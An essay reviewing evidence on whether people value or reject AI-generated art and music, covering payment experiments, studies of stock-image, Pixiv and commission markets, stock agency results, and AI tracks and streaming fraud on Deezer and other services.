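For *The Creativity of AI*, Prisse (2026) commissioned charcoal drawings of animals, minimalist logos and watercolour landscapes from human artists, then made new versions of them with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Participants rated the AI versions as more creative and bid more for the AI landscapes. Visible errors did not make the AI pictures seem less creative. The experiment mostly tests which pictures people find more attractive, and a buyer could prefer an AI landscape while still placing some value on human authorship.

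Sikhondze, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Willing to Pay for Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Products?*, compared functional, creative and hybrid products. They found that people's intrinsic desire for a product, which they call psychological value, was important for creative products such as wall art. But disclosing that a person had made a product did not affect willingness to pay for either the functional product or the highly creative one. This is evidence against the idea that people will always pay extra for art made by a person.

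### Why people pay more for handmade goods

People paid extra for human work long before AI. In 1899 the economist Thorstein Veblen observed that a hand-wrought silver spoon was usually no more useful than a machine-made one, and argued that it appealed to people partly because it was expensive. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* compares the lower value people place on work disclosed as AI-made with their long-standing willingness to pay more for goods described as "handmade" or "artisanal".

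In *The Handmade Effect* (2015), Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer found that people were more attracted to products described as handmade, largely because such products seemed to contain the maker's love. People preferred handmade gifts for those they loved but not for more distant acquaintances, and they paid more for handmade gifts when they wanted to express love than when they wanted the best-performing product.

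Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni (2021) found that people's preference for human over robotic labour was stronger when they bought something for its symbolic value, for example to express who they were, than when they bought it for its function. This was partly because they wanted symbolic purchases to be unique.

A minute of a computer game is a poor symbol of love or identity, because nobody will see the buyer playing it and she cannot give it as a gift. Research on handmade goods therefore predicts little or no premium in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, so their result does not contradict it. That research is only indirect evidence about AI art, because it compares handmade and machine-made physical objects. A digital illustration may seem less handmade than a hand-knitted scarf, even when a person spent a week drawing it.

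### When a human maker might add value

Naming the maker does not seem to be enough to make people pay more. Jason Brown's name did not raise offers for the short story, but many participants had probably never read him and knew him only from a biographical note. Someone who had enjoyed his books for years might have offered more. None of these label experiments tested buyers who already cared about the maker.

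A famous name can also raise the price of work that relies heavily on AI. At Christie's 2025 auction of AI art, a work by Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst sold for $94,500 including fees, according to The Art Newspaper (2025). They had trained an image model on altered pictures of Herndon, and the work shows a cartoonish version of her in a spacesuit. Someone who buys a particular object connected with two known artists may care far more about who conceived it than about whether a model produced the final image.

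People who imitate an artist with AI can capture some of her commercial value. Schweidel (2024), in *Generative AI and Artists*, reports that putting an artist's name in the prompt made people willing to pay more for products featuring the resulting image. A company selling phone cases could therefore profit from the artist's style without hiring her. She would keep that extra value only if buyers cared that she made the picture, not just that it looked like her work.

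A human painter may benefit from selling unique work, since a buyer can own the only original painting but not the only copy of a song on a streaming service. She may also benefit because buyers can display her work. Abel and Johnson point out that their participants chose in private, whereas some people might pay for human writing partly to show others what they value. Similarly, a human-made print in the living room can start a conversation about the artist, and its owner can enjoy having supported her.

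*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) distinguishes two forms that demand for verified human work could take. Buyers might pay a fixed premium for it, or they might want it more because it is expensive, as Veblen thought they did with some luxuries. The paper notes that nobody has yet systematically documented the second pattern for human-made goods competing with AI.

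Comparison with AI work could also increase the value of a human contribution. In the ratings experiments in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people gave an artist who had worked with AI more credit when they compared the result with art made by AI alone. Columbia Business School's account of that research suggests that artists may be able to protect their prices by clearly distinguishing their work from AI art. But many buyers in the games experiment saw labelled games of both kinds and still did not measurably favour the human-made ones.

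An experiment with haiku mugs could separate several of these explanations. Researchers could take bids on the same mug, with the haiku labelled as written by a human or by AI, from people buying for themselves and people buying for a parent. They could then repeat the test with a poet the buyers already loved. If the human label raised bids only for gifts or only for the favourite poet, a mug company would know when it was worth paying a person to write the haiku.

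## What happened when AI images entered the market

When AI enters a real market, it changes what is for sale as new sellers join and others leave, and customers have to search through the resulting selection. The payment experiments didn't capture these effects because researchers chose what people could buy. Three studies measured them using the arrival of image generators in 2022.

All three studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a website sells pictures of tennis balls and pictures of Starbucks cafés. It begins to accept AI images of tennis balls but not of Starbucks cafés.

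| Category | Monthly sales before | Monthly sales after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis balls (open to AI) | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Starbucks (closed to AI) | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Estimated effect of AI | | | +20 |

Sales of tennis-ball pictures rose by 30, but sales of Starbucks pictures rose by 10 without any AI, perhaps because the website advertised more. Subtracting those 10 leaves 20 extra tennis-ball sales attributed to AI, rather than the 30 a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

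This estimate assumes that the two categories would have grown equally without AI. Researchers can check whether their sales followed the same trend before AI images arrived, but not whether they would have continued to do so without them. The estimate also assumes that AI didn't affect sales in the closed category. If AI pictures drew five customers away from Starbucks pictures, that category would have grown by 15 sales without AI, and the method would overstate the effect of AI by five sales.

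### A marketplace opens to AI images

Goldberg and Lam applied this method to a marketplace with almost half a billion images and videos. They collected 3.3 million images from 1,841 keyword searches and treated each keyword as a small market. The site announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI images and began doing so six months later. It kept 395 of these markets closed to them, mainly because of copyright concerns about pictures of brands such as Chanel and Starbucks.

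Customers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and an AI image counts toward that number like any other. They can see the AI labels and filter by them. Sellers have a strong reason to label honestly, since the site suspends those it catches lying and removes all their images. A customer who objected to AI could therefore avoid it without paying more, though finding another picture would take some effort.

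In the paper's introduction, Goldberg and Lam report that new images rose by 78% and total sales by 39%, and Waikar repeats both figures. These are changes in logarithms, which understate large increases. The conversion is:

percentage change = 100 × (e^(change in logarithm) − 1)

A change of 0.786 in the logarithm of new images therefore means a rise of 119%, the figure given later in the paper. The table compares the converted figures with the revised estimates that Goldberg presented a year later in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026).

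| Monthly outcome | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Active sellers | +88% | +47% |
| Sellers not using AI | -23% | -29% |
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New non-AI images | -20% | -15% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of non-AI images | -32% | -28% |

The estimates of lost non-AI sales are much more consistent than those of overall growth. The growth estimates call for caution partly because the original data showed whether an image had ever sold, but not when. The main analysis assumed that each sale happened in the month the image appeared. When Goldberg and Lam spread the sales over a typical delay, the estimated rise in total sales shrank from 48% to 13%, while the estimated fall in non-AI sales was 34%.

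That fall was partly because there were fewer non-AI images to buy. Sellers began to leave soon after the announcement, and the number of new images fell by 11% over the next six months. But the chance that a new non-AI image would sell also fell, by 5.6 percentage points in the 2025 estimates. Goldberg and Lam take this as strong evidence that customers were replacing non-AI images with AI ones.

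The 2026 estimates also allow a rough calculation of how readily customers bought AI images. Before the change, about 24% of new images in the open markets sold. The table applies the estimated changes to a baseline of 1,000 new images.

| Images | New | Sold | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 240 | 24% |
| After: non-AI | 850 | 173 | 20% |
| After: AI | 1,510 | 264 | 17% |

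AI images would be slightly less likely to sell than non-AI ones but would still account for about 60% of sales. This calculation applies average percentage changes across many markets to a single market, so the small gap between 17% and 20% may not be real. If it is, it could reflect a mild dislike of AI or too many similar AI pictures. Widespread refusal to buy AI images would have produced a much larger gap.

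These customers are mostly businesses choosing pictures for other people to look at. The difference between buyers and viewers matters most for pictures of people, since the public is especially uneasy about AI-generated people in advertising. The buyers evidently did not avoid AI faces. In markets made up mainly of pictures of people, total sales rose by 59%, compared with 33% in other markets, and non-AI sales fell by just over 30% in both groups.

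### Quality, variety and niche subjects

To measure quality, Goldberg and Lam trained a model to predict which images would sell, using images uploaded before the change. New images scored slightly higher after AI arrived, even with AI images excluded, which suggests that the weaker human sellers were leaving. In the revised estimates, quality rose by 10% overall and by 2% for non-AI images. Pictures that resemble past best-sellers score higher, so the score measures commercial appeal rather than artistic merit.

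They also used software to map the images, placing similar ones close together. AI images often appeared in areas that earlier pictures had left empty, which made the collection more varied, but they then crowded those areas. Goldberg now emphasises this crowding, which may limit how useful the extra images are. He also finds that non-AI sellers responded by moving into niches.

The effects also depended on how many pictures a subject already had. Goldberg and Lam divided the markets at the median of 374 images.

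| Change after AI arrived | Smaller markets | Larger markets |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +163% | +85% |
| New non-AI images | -13% | -25% |
| Total sales | +63% | +35% |
| Sales of non-AI images | -23% | -38% |
| Chance that a new non-AI image sells | -7.2 points | -4.2 points |

Sales grew more in the smaller markets, probably because customers had wanted pictures that nobody had made. Suppose a blogger needs a picture of a beekeeper in a wheelchair. A photographer would have to hire a model and find some hives for what might be a single sale, so the picture may not exist. An AI seller can make it in minutes, and the blogger buys an image she would otherwise have done without. If she needs a picture of a tennis ball, an AI image is more likely to replace a photograph she could have bought.

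Goldberg and Lam nevertheless warn that human work in niche markets is particularly at risk. Non-AI sales fell less in those markets than elsewhere, but each new image's chance of selling fell more. For example, a photographer who staged a picture of a beekeeper used to have almost no competition and may now compete with forty versions of it.

### Illustrators on Pixiv

Pixiv is the largest website for sharing art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. Its users look at pictures for their own enjoyment, mostly for free, unlike the customers of a stock-image site. In October 2022 the American company Anlatan gave its NovelAI service an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November, AI images made up about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics.

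*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares illustrators with comic artists. An illustration can stand alone, but a comic needs the same character to look the same in every panel. When the researchers asked NovelAI twice for a character playing the guitar in a business suit, the guitar and the shirt changed between the two pictures. Both groups of artists use the same website, so the comparison filters out changes that affected everyone on it.

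After the launch, established illustrators uploaded 10.1% fewer posts relative to comic artists. The drop was 14.3% for commercial illustrators, most of whose earlier posts linked to sites where they earned money, and 9.4% for the rest. The most prolific 1% uploaded about 15% fewer posts, while the least active half uploaded about 7% more, perhaps because AI helped some of them with sketches or details.

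Fewer than 0.5% of the established artists switched to posting AI images, and newcomers uploaded most of the AI work. A newcomer who made illustrations with AI posted about 15 times a month, compared with less than twice for an established illustrator.

Uploads measure what artists supply, and an artist might post less for reasons unrelated to demand, such as fear that AI companies will train on her work. Bookmarks, which save a post to a user's personal collection, are better evidence about the audience. Kim and colleagues used the date of each bookmark to follow attention month by month. Bookmarks per illustration fell by about 30% relative to comics.

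The loss was larger in franchises with more AI competition. Kim and colleagues measured that competition in each franchise, such as *Pokémon* or the video game *Genshin Impact*, by dividing the number of new AI illustrations per month by the number of illustrations per month before the launch. Their estimates imply that where this ratio was one half, bookmarks fell about 45% further than in a franchise with no AI pictures. Uploads also tended to fall more in franchises with more AI, but that pattern was weaker and could more easily be due to chance.

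This is evidence that AI pictures took attention from human ones, but not that users approved of AI or preferred it. Suppose a fan saves ten pictures a week. If AI pictures fill her search results and three of the ten she saves are now AI-generated, human artists lose 30% of her bookmarks even if she likes their work better. Recent AI illustrations received fewer bookmarks each than recent human ones, about 63 a month compared with 75. Pixiv labels these posts as AI, so many users could have known they were saving AI-generated work.

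The 30% figure may be too high if some fans grew tired of AI illustrations and read more comics instead. Their bookmarks would then count twice, as a loss for illustrations and a gain for comics, the comparison group.

Illustrators also changed what they drew. Kim and colleagues looked at the 15% of illustrators whose usual subjects had attracted the most AI work. The share of these artists' tags (descriptive labels such as "black hair") that were common on AI posts fell by about two percentage points, from around 20%. Artists who worked on the most affected franchises also spread their work over slightly more franchises. For example, someone who had drawn only *Pokémon* might add *Naruto*.

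These changes were small, and part of the change in tags might have happened anyway. The researchers picked artists who had used certain tags unusually often, and people who do anything unusually often tend to do it less later. The data also cover only six months after the launch, a short time for an artist to change direction or find other work.

### Commissions in China

Neither study shows what happens when AI lowers the price customers pay for art, because the stock-image site kept its prices fixed and Pixiv is mostly free to view. On the Chinese platform Mihuashi, customers commission pictures by posting a description and a price range, then choose among the artists who offer to do the work.

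China had little access to image generators until 6 October 2022, when hackers leaked NovelAI's model and anyone could then download it. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) compared orders for full-length anime characters, which the model drew well, with orders for wallpapers, which it was unlikely to draw well. The study used about 197,000 orders from January 2022 to February 2023.

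The paper reports that prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These figures are again changes in logarithms. If they were percentages, the 64% price cut with 121% more orders would have reduced revenue by about 20%. Converted to percentages, the average price fell by 47%, orders rose by 235% and revenue rose by 76%.

Most of the extra orders were for personal use, with an estimated increase of about 130 personal orders a week and 37 commercial ones. Commercial prices fell only slightly. The average price may therefore have fallen partly because new customers had small budgets, rather than because existing customers paid half as much. For example, a student who could never afford a portrait of her role-playing character might order one at the new price.

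Artists who had joined before the leak completed 97% of the later orders, so newcomers with generators did not displace them. But each order brought in about half as much money as before. An established artist could earn more only by finishing pictures faster, perhaps by using the leaked model. Zhang and colleagues did not observe which artists used the model or what they told their customers. The results show a large demand for cheap custom art, but not whether those customers would knowingly choose AI work.

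The comparison is also less reliable than the other two because it rests on one category of each kind. If fans of a popular new game had ordered more character portraits that autumn, the method would have attributed those extra orders to AI. The prices are the lowest amounts customers offered, not what they finally paid.

### Auctions of AI art

Works made with AI have sometimes sold for very high prices. In October 2018 Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, which the French collective Obvious had made with an early image model, for $432,500. The auction house had expected at most $10,000. In November 2024 Sotheby's sold a portrait of Alan Turing by Ai-Da, a robot built to make art, for about $1.08 million, more than Christie's entire AI sale brought in a few months later.

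These prices are weak evidence of wider demand, because two determined bidders are enough to produce a high price. If one of 10,000 collectors will bid up to $500,000 for a picture and another will bid up to $400,000, it will sell for slightly more than $400,000 even if the other 9,998 dislike it. The price would be the same if those 9,998 loved the picture but could spend only $1,000 each.

Early buyers may also have paid for historical significance. Christie's promoted the Belamy portrait as the first AI work offered by a major auction house, a distinction no later picture can have. Auction results are evidence that some collectors accept AI as part of an artist's method, but they are weaker evidence that households want AI pictures on their walls.

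### Stock agencies in 2025 and 2026

The three market studies mostly describe 2022 to early 2024, when AI images were still fairly new. At first, AI images seemed unusually profitable for sellers. Notebookcheck's *AI-generated images found to make more money on Adobe Stock* reports early figures of 17 cents a month for the average AI image and less than 4 cents for other images. The AI images were all recent, but many of the others had probably been on sale for years, so the comparison overstates the advantage of AI images.

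By May 2025, AI images made up almost half of Adobe Stock's collection, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). Sellers had uploaded more than 300 million of them in three years. Photographers took 20 years to reach that number with real photographs. Each new AI image now competes with many others, so the early earnings are a poor guide to what a seller could make today.

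Business at several agencies has since weakened. Shutterstock's revenue fell 33% from a year earlier to $173.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (secwatch.observer, *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M*, 2026).

| Shutterstock, third quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 1,060,000 | 890,000 | -16% |
| Paid downloads | 111.7 million | 90.9 million | -19% |

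Revenue from content fell by 19% as well. Adobe's president, David Wadhwani, told investors in 2026 that the traditional stock business had seen "a steeper decline than we expected", as quoted by Pieter12 in *Adobe's AI tool is destroying its own stock photo business*. Schonauer (2026), in an article with the same title, cites the financial site 24/7 Wall St.'s explanation that customers are turning to Adobe's own image generator, Firefly.

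These before-and-after figures have no closed market for comparison, so they can't show how much of the decline AI caused. They do raise the possibility that customers now make their own images, which had seemed less important in the earlier data. Goldberg and Lam thought customers of their marketplace were unlikely to do this because they valued its reliable sourcing and copyright protection. If customers now do, demand for AI images can grow while sales on stock sites fall, because agencies' sales figures don't include images that people generate themselves.

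Other customers may leave because they want photographs and find too many AI images. In the forum thread *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025), a customer who cancelled a free trial of Adobe Stock in October 2025 complained of finding few real photos. The customer added that anyone who wanted AI images could make them without paying Adobe $30 a month. Falling subscriptions could therefore reflect acceptance of AI, rejection of it, or both in the same person.

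Labels may also have become less reliable. In *Adobe Stock is no longer fit for professional use*, another Adobe Stock user said that at least three of ten items downloaded for a video were AI-generated. A second user, who has to tell the public when images are AI-generated, complained of having to guess which ones are. A few complaints don't show how common mislabelling is. But if it has become common, sales records are now weaker evidence of what customers knowingly choose than they were in Goldberg and Lam's study.

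Getty Images filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Getty Images Files For US Bankruptcy, Advances Restructuring Plan* (2026), attributed the collapse of Getty's planned merger with Shutterstock to heavy debt and growing competition from AI images. But the bankruptcy is poor evidence that customers no longer want human photographs. Getty's revenue had fallen by only 2.5% in the second quarter, according to StockStory's *Getty Images (NYSE:GETY) Misses Q2 CY2026 Revenue Estimates, Stock Drops 15.2%* (2026), and ending the merger had cost it more than $100 million.

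The weakness was concentrated in Getty's services for advertising agencies and in iStock, its cheaper online shop, while sales to large companies grew. CFi.CN's *GETY二季度业绩大失预期 AI搜索颠覆与并购成本双重打击* (2026) reports management's view that generative AI had reduced the number of visitors iStock got from search engines. Management also said clients were making more of their own content, a trend AI had accelerated. So AI can reduce a photo agency's sales even if no one chooses an AI picture over a photograph, because customers who get their answers from a chatbot may never reach the shop.

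Growth among large companies suggests that some customers will still pay for photographs from a source they trust. A newspaper covering a football match needs a picture of what happened, so an AI-generated image of a goal would be useless however good it looked. The Getty family and the investment firm Koch Equity Development have committed up to $533 million to Getty Images. In Getty Images' *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment* (2026), a Koch executive, whose firm has an interest in promoting the company, calls it a "critical source of authentic imagery".

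Better generators would also make the early studies harder to repeat. In 2022, comic artists were a useful comparison group for illustrators because AI could not keep an object such as a guitar consistent from one panel to the next. Newer generators are much better at this. If AI now takes readers from comics too, the gap between illustrators and comic artists could shrink while both groups lose attention, and researchers using the same method would wrongly conclude that the effect of AI was fading.

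## What happens on music streaming services

Subscribers to a music service make hundreds of small choices each month, many of them by letting the next song play, whereas a business that licenses a picture makes one deliberate choice. Subscribers pay the same fee whatever they play, so avoiding AI music costs them nothing as long as they can recognise it. The most detailed public figures come from Deezer, which has used software to detect fully AI-generated tracks since January 2025.

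### Uploads and streams on Deezer

The table combines figures from Deezer's announcements with earlier figures from The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026), GBH's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) and Belfiore's *plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (2026). A dash means these sources give no figure.

| Date | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of new uploads | Share of all streams |
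|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | – | about 10% | – |
| April 2025 | – | 18% | – |
| August 2025 | nearly 30,000 | about 20% | – |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | – |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1% to 3% |

AI tracks seem to have added to other music uploads without replacing many of them. If 50,000 AI tracks a day were 34% of uploads in November 2025, about 97,000 other tracks were uploaded each day. The same calculation gives about 95,000 for April 2026. By contrast, on the stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied, people who didn't use AI uploaded fewer pictures once AI images arrived.

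The detection software probably adds little error to these figures. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) says the software misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. But the share of streams is hard to interpret because many of the listeners are computer programs.

### How streaming fraud works

Most services put a fixed share of their revenue into a royalty pool and divide it in proportion to plays. Friedrichsen and colleagues report that streaming services took in $20.4 billion in 2024 and that 70% of it went to artists and their labels. An act with 1% of the plays receives 1% of the pool, even if nobody was listening to those plays.

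Take a small service with 1,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month and together play a million songs. The pool is $7,000, or 0.7 cents a play. A fraudster could then take four steps:

1. He generates 10,000 songs with an AI tool and uploads them under the names of invented artists.
2. He opens ten subscriptions, which cost him $100 a month.
3. He runs a program, or bot, that makes each account play 10,000 of his tracks a month. If the tracks last two minutes, each account plays for about 11 hours a day.
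4. He collects his royalties.

The bots have added 100,000 plays to the original million, so he receives one eleventh of the pool. His subscriptions have raised the pool to $7,070, so he gets $643 for the $100 he spent on them. The real artists share the remaining $6,427, which is $573 less than before.

AI makes the first step easier. If ten accounts played one song 100,000 times, the service would probably notice. Playing 10,000 songs ten times each would look much more normal, since Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026) counts 253 million tracks worldwide, of which 120.5 million had ten plays or fewer in 2025. Before song generators existed, a fraudster had to record, buy or steal those 10,000 songs.

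In 2025, Deezer classed up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks as fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. It pays no royalties on streams it classes as fraudulent. Most streaming fraud still used other music. AI tracks made up about 0.5% of Deezer's streams in November 2025. If 85% of those were fraudulent, fraudulent AI streams were roughly 0.4% of all streams, or about a twentieth of the total fraud.

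### How much genuine listening remains

To estimate the real audience for AI tracks, we can remove the fraudulent plays:

genuine AI listening = AI share of streams × (1 − fraudulent share)

If AI-generated music accounts for 1% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, genuine listening to it makes up 0.15% of all streams. If it accounts for 3%, the figure is 0.45%. The table also shows the results for lower fraud rates.

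| AI share of streams | 85% fraudulent | 70% fraudulent | 50% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.30% | 0.50% |
| 3% | 0.45% | 0.90% | 1.50% |

The 85% column is only an illustration. Deezer says "up to" 85%, so the average may be lower, and the figure describes 2025, while the share of 1% to 3% comes from mid-2026. In November 2025, Deezer estimated the fraud at up to 70%. AI tracks had 0.5% of streams at the time, so that estimate also leaves 0.15% of all streams as genuine listening, which may have since grown several times over or hardly at all. Any fraud Deezer fails to catch also counts as genuine listening, while a real person who plays the same rain sounds all night might be mistaken for a bot.

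Apple Music reports a similarly small audience for AI-generated music. In April 2026 its head, Oliver Schusser, said that fully AI-generated tracks make up more than a third of the tracks it receives but less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*.

### Why a small share does not prove rejection

The Ankler, an entertainment newsletter, concludes from Apple's figures that AI songs "aren't landing with consumers". That may be true, but a song can also fail because nobody comes across it.

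Deezer removes AI tracks from its automatic recommendations and editorial playlists, and says this is why they get a small share of streams. Listeners have to search for these tracks, follow a link or transfer them from another service, so the small share doesn't show that listeners dislike them.

Deezer's research director, Manuel Moussallam, told GBH that the company had wondered whether AI music was becoming a niche genre or whether young people were switching to it. Deezer took AI tracks out of its playlists partly to see how many people would still seek them out, and it found mostly spam. This is good evidence against a large, devoted following, but it doesn't show much about whether people would mind an AI track that simply came up next.

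Most human music gets few plays too. According to Luminate, 88% of all tracks had 1,000 plays or fewer in 2025, while about 541,000 tracks, roughly one in 470, received almost half of all streams. New music also competes with everything recorded before it. Americans played songs 1.4 trillion times on audio services in 2025, and only 334 billion of those plays, about 24%, went to tracks up to 18 months old. Fleetwood Mac's "Dreams", from 1977, was the 28th most-streamed song in the country. Nearly all fully AI-generated tracks are recent and come from little-known acts, so they would have a small share of listening even if audiences were indifferent to AI.

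A fair test would compare AI tracks with human tracks by equally unknown acts, in the same genre and uploaded in the same week. The service would recommend both equally often and exclude fraudulent plays. It could then count how often people skipped each track, saved it or came back to it. If listeners finished 60% of the human tracks and 58% of the AI tracks, there would be little sign of rejection, even if AI's share of total streams were small. If they finished only 30% of the AI tracks, that would suggest strong rejection.

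Comparing average plays per track will become harder. Deezer announced in July 2026 that it would delete AI tracks that nobody had played for six months, along with those used for fraud. Deleting unplayed tracks raises the average even if people don't listen to more AI music.

### AI songs in people's playlists

Of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one AI track in their playlists. This seems to suggest that audiences don't reject AI music, but in a survey Wendel reports alongside that figure, 74% of streaming users thought they had no AI tracks in their playlists.

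The 57% and the 74% come from different groups of people. If the groups were alike, at least 31% of people would have AI music without knowing it, because the two figures add up to 131%. But the new subscribers had made the effort to move their playlists to another service, so they may be keener listeners with longer playlists, which would give them more chances to have an AI track. Some may also have chosen Deezer to avoid AI music, since the service announced a filter for it that month.

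One track is also a low bar. If AI tracks were scattered at random, the chance of having at least one would be:

chance = 1 − (1 − AI share of tracks)^(number of tracks)

The table shows how small the AI share could be and still produce a figure of 57%.

| Tracks in each person's playlists | AI share needed | About one track in |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.42% | 240 |
| 500 | 0.17% | 590 |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 1,200 |

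These shares are close to the 0.15% to 0.45% of genuine listening estimated above, so most people can have AI music in their playlists even if it is a tiny part of what they hear. A few fans probably have dozens of AI tracks each, in which case the average share would have to be higher to reach 57%. Detection errors would lower it, because at the maximum error rate Deezer gives, the software would wrongly find an AI track in about 5% of collections of 500 songs made entirely by humans.

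The finding is still useful, because many of these people must have liked a song enough to save it, even if they didn't know its origin and never played it again.

### AI acts with real audiences

A few AI acts have become popular enough for journalists to investigate them, so there is evidence of what happened to their audiences afterwards. In June 2025, two albums by an unknown rock band called The Velvet Sundown appeared on Spotify. Listeners found the songs in Discover Weekly, a playlist that Spotify's software compiles for each user, and began asking on Reddit whether the band existed, according to Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown*. The act had more than 1.4 million monthly listeners around the time it admitted on its own accounts that it was "not quite human, not quite machine".

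By September, about two months after the band was exposed as AI-generated, it had roughly 400,000 listeners, according to UPM's *AI impact on the music industry* (2025), a blog post from Madrid's technical university. That is a fall of about 70%, but disapproval may not have caused most of it. News stories had sent many people to hear the band, and they had little reason to return. Discover Weekly may also have stopped suggesting it. The 400,000 who remained had not necessarily accepted AI music. Some were probably just curious, according to the post, and others may have heard the songs in playlists without opening the band's profile, which had changed to reflect its origin.

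Xania Monet is a better example of an artist whose audience could easily have known that AI was involved. Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Mississippi, created the singer and writes the lyrics, so the songs are near the border between AI-assisted and fully AI-generated work. In September 2025 the press reported that Jones had received an advance of up to $3 million. "How Was I Supposed to Know?" still reached the top 30 of Billboard's adult R&B radio chart, making Monet the first AI artist to appear on a Billboard radio chart. Publicity about AI evidently did not stop stations from playing the song. But radio programmers choose what to broadcast, so the chart only indirectly reflects what listeners want.

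The success of Breaking Rust, an AI country act, is easier to exaggerate. Its song "Walk My Walk" topped Billboard's chart of country downloads in the week ending 6 November 2025, but it needed only about 2,500 sales to do so because few people still buy single songs.

| Year | Number one in country downloads | Sales that week |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Luke Combs, "Forever After All" | 11,100 |
| 2024 | Morgan Wallen, "Love Somebody" | 5,200 |
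| 2025 | Breaking Rust, "Walk My Walk" | 2,500 |

The song had 2,500 buyers, although it was also available to stream. Buying a song is stronger evidence of interest than playing it in the background, but 2,500 buyers in a country of about 340 million people are almost no evidence about the general public.

Larger successes have followed. Luminate's *2026 Midyear Report* (2026) names "Papaoutai (Afro Soul)" as the most popular AI-assisted song of the first 24 weeks of 2026, with 210.7 million audio streams and a world rank of 282nd. Only a tiny fraction of human-made songs do as well, but much of this song's appeal came from a tune people already loved, because it was a new version of a hit by the Belgian singer Stromae. KLKN-TV's *Latin and country surge in the US* (2026) puts total streams for the first half of the year at 2.8 trillion, so the song's share was less than 0.01%.

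Listeners to other acts may not know that the music is AI-generated. 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In* describes Slime Dot, an act presented as a young R&B singer from Las Vegas, which had more than 100,000 monthly listeners on Spotify. In a magazine interview published in May 2026, Slime Dot denied being an AI artist, and the magazine later added a correction. Another act, Qajar Jazz, was releasing hours of Iranian jazz every week to nearly 30,000 monthly listeners. Many comments on its YouTube videos suggest that people thought the musicians were real, although YouTube labels the videos as AI-generated in the fine print. These listeners like the sound, but they might stop listening after learning that it is AI-generated, particularly if they came to the music to support Iranian culture during the war.

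AI acts still earn little from streaming. SoullessMusic, a website that tracks suspected AI acts on Spotify, estimates that those in its database earn a combined $5.7 million a year. That is about 0.04% of what streaming services paid artists and labels in 2024. The database covers few acts and relies on imperfect detection software, so the true total could be much higher. Paste Magazine's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million* reports a similar estimate from Kapwing, a company that sells AI editing tools.

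### Whether labels change what people play

When an act is exposed as AI-generated, its publicity, recommendations and label all change at once. A service could isolate the label's effect by showing the label to a random half of users, recommending the same songs to everyone and comparing how often each group skipped or replayed them. No service appears to have published such an experiment. Deezer began labelling AI music for all users in June 2025 while also keeping those tracks out of recommendations, so its figures cannot separate the two effects.

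The closest evidence comes from studies done outside streaming services. In the music experiment by Friedrichsen and colleagues, listeners who knew that AI had made a song also said they were less likely to replay it. But on a streaming service, a song can come up again in a playlist without the listener choosing it.

Labels may also change how people listen. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes two studies by Wu and Holmes, in which 399 Americans heard short instrumental pieces and reported whether they had imagined a story. They were less likely to imagine one when the music was labeled as AI, even if a person had composed it. This could matter much more to people who listen attentively than to those who play music in the background.

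Deezer's AI music filter, due by the end of 2026, could provide better evidence. In the company's latest survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like one. If only 4% of Deezer's users turn it on, that would suggest that most people who say they would like a filter don't care enough to change a setting, though some may never find it and others may rarely hear AI music on Deezer.

### Making songs instead of listening to them

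Streaming figures cover only a small share of AI music. According to an opinion article published by ArcaMax in early 2026, Suno, the best-known song generator, produces 7 million songs a day. Deezer receives about 90,000 AI tracks a day from all generators combined, equal to about 1.3% of Suno's output alone. Many of the other songs are failed attempts, since a user may generate ten versions to get one she likes. Others are birthday songs, jokes for a group chat or music that someone makes just to hear it.

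People also pay to make AI songs. In November 2025 Suno reported annual revenue of about $200 million and said that nearly 100 million people had used it. At $10 a month, the price of its cheapest paid plan, that revenue would come from about 1.7 million subscribers, fewer than one in fifty of the people who had tried it. Some of them presumably hope to become artists or to defraud streaming services. Even so, $200 million is about 35 times SoullessMusic's estimate of what its AI acts earn in a year, so demand for making AI songs may be much larger than demand for listening to other people's.

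A person who makes a song has a reason to like it that other listeners don't. If a father generates a song about his daughter's hamster, he chose the subject and the jokes, and she will want to hear it repeatedly. No professional musician has lost a commission, because the father would never have hired one. The same is true of the blogger who wanted a picture of a beekeeper in a wheelchair and would not have hired an illustrator.

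His daughter's thirty plays replace thirty plays of something else. But human musicians as a group lose nothing as long as he keeps his streaming subscription, because his fee still goes into the pool and they divide it among fewer plays. They would be worse off if he uploaded the song to the service and played it there, because the song would then take a share of the pool. They would lose most if he began to enjoy his own songs so much that he cancelled the subscription.

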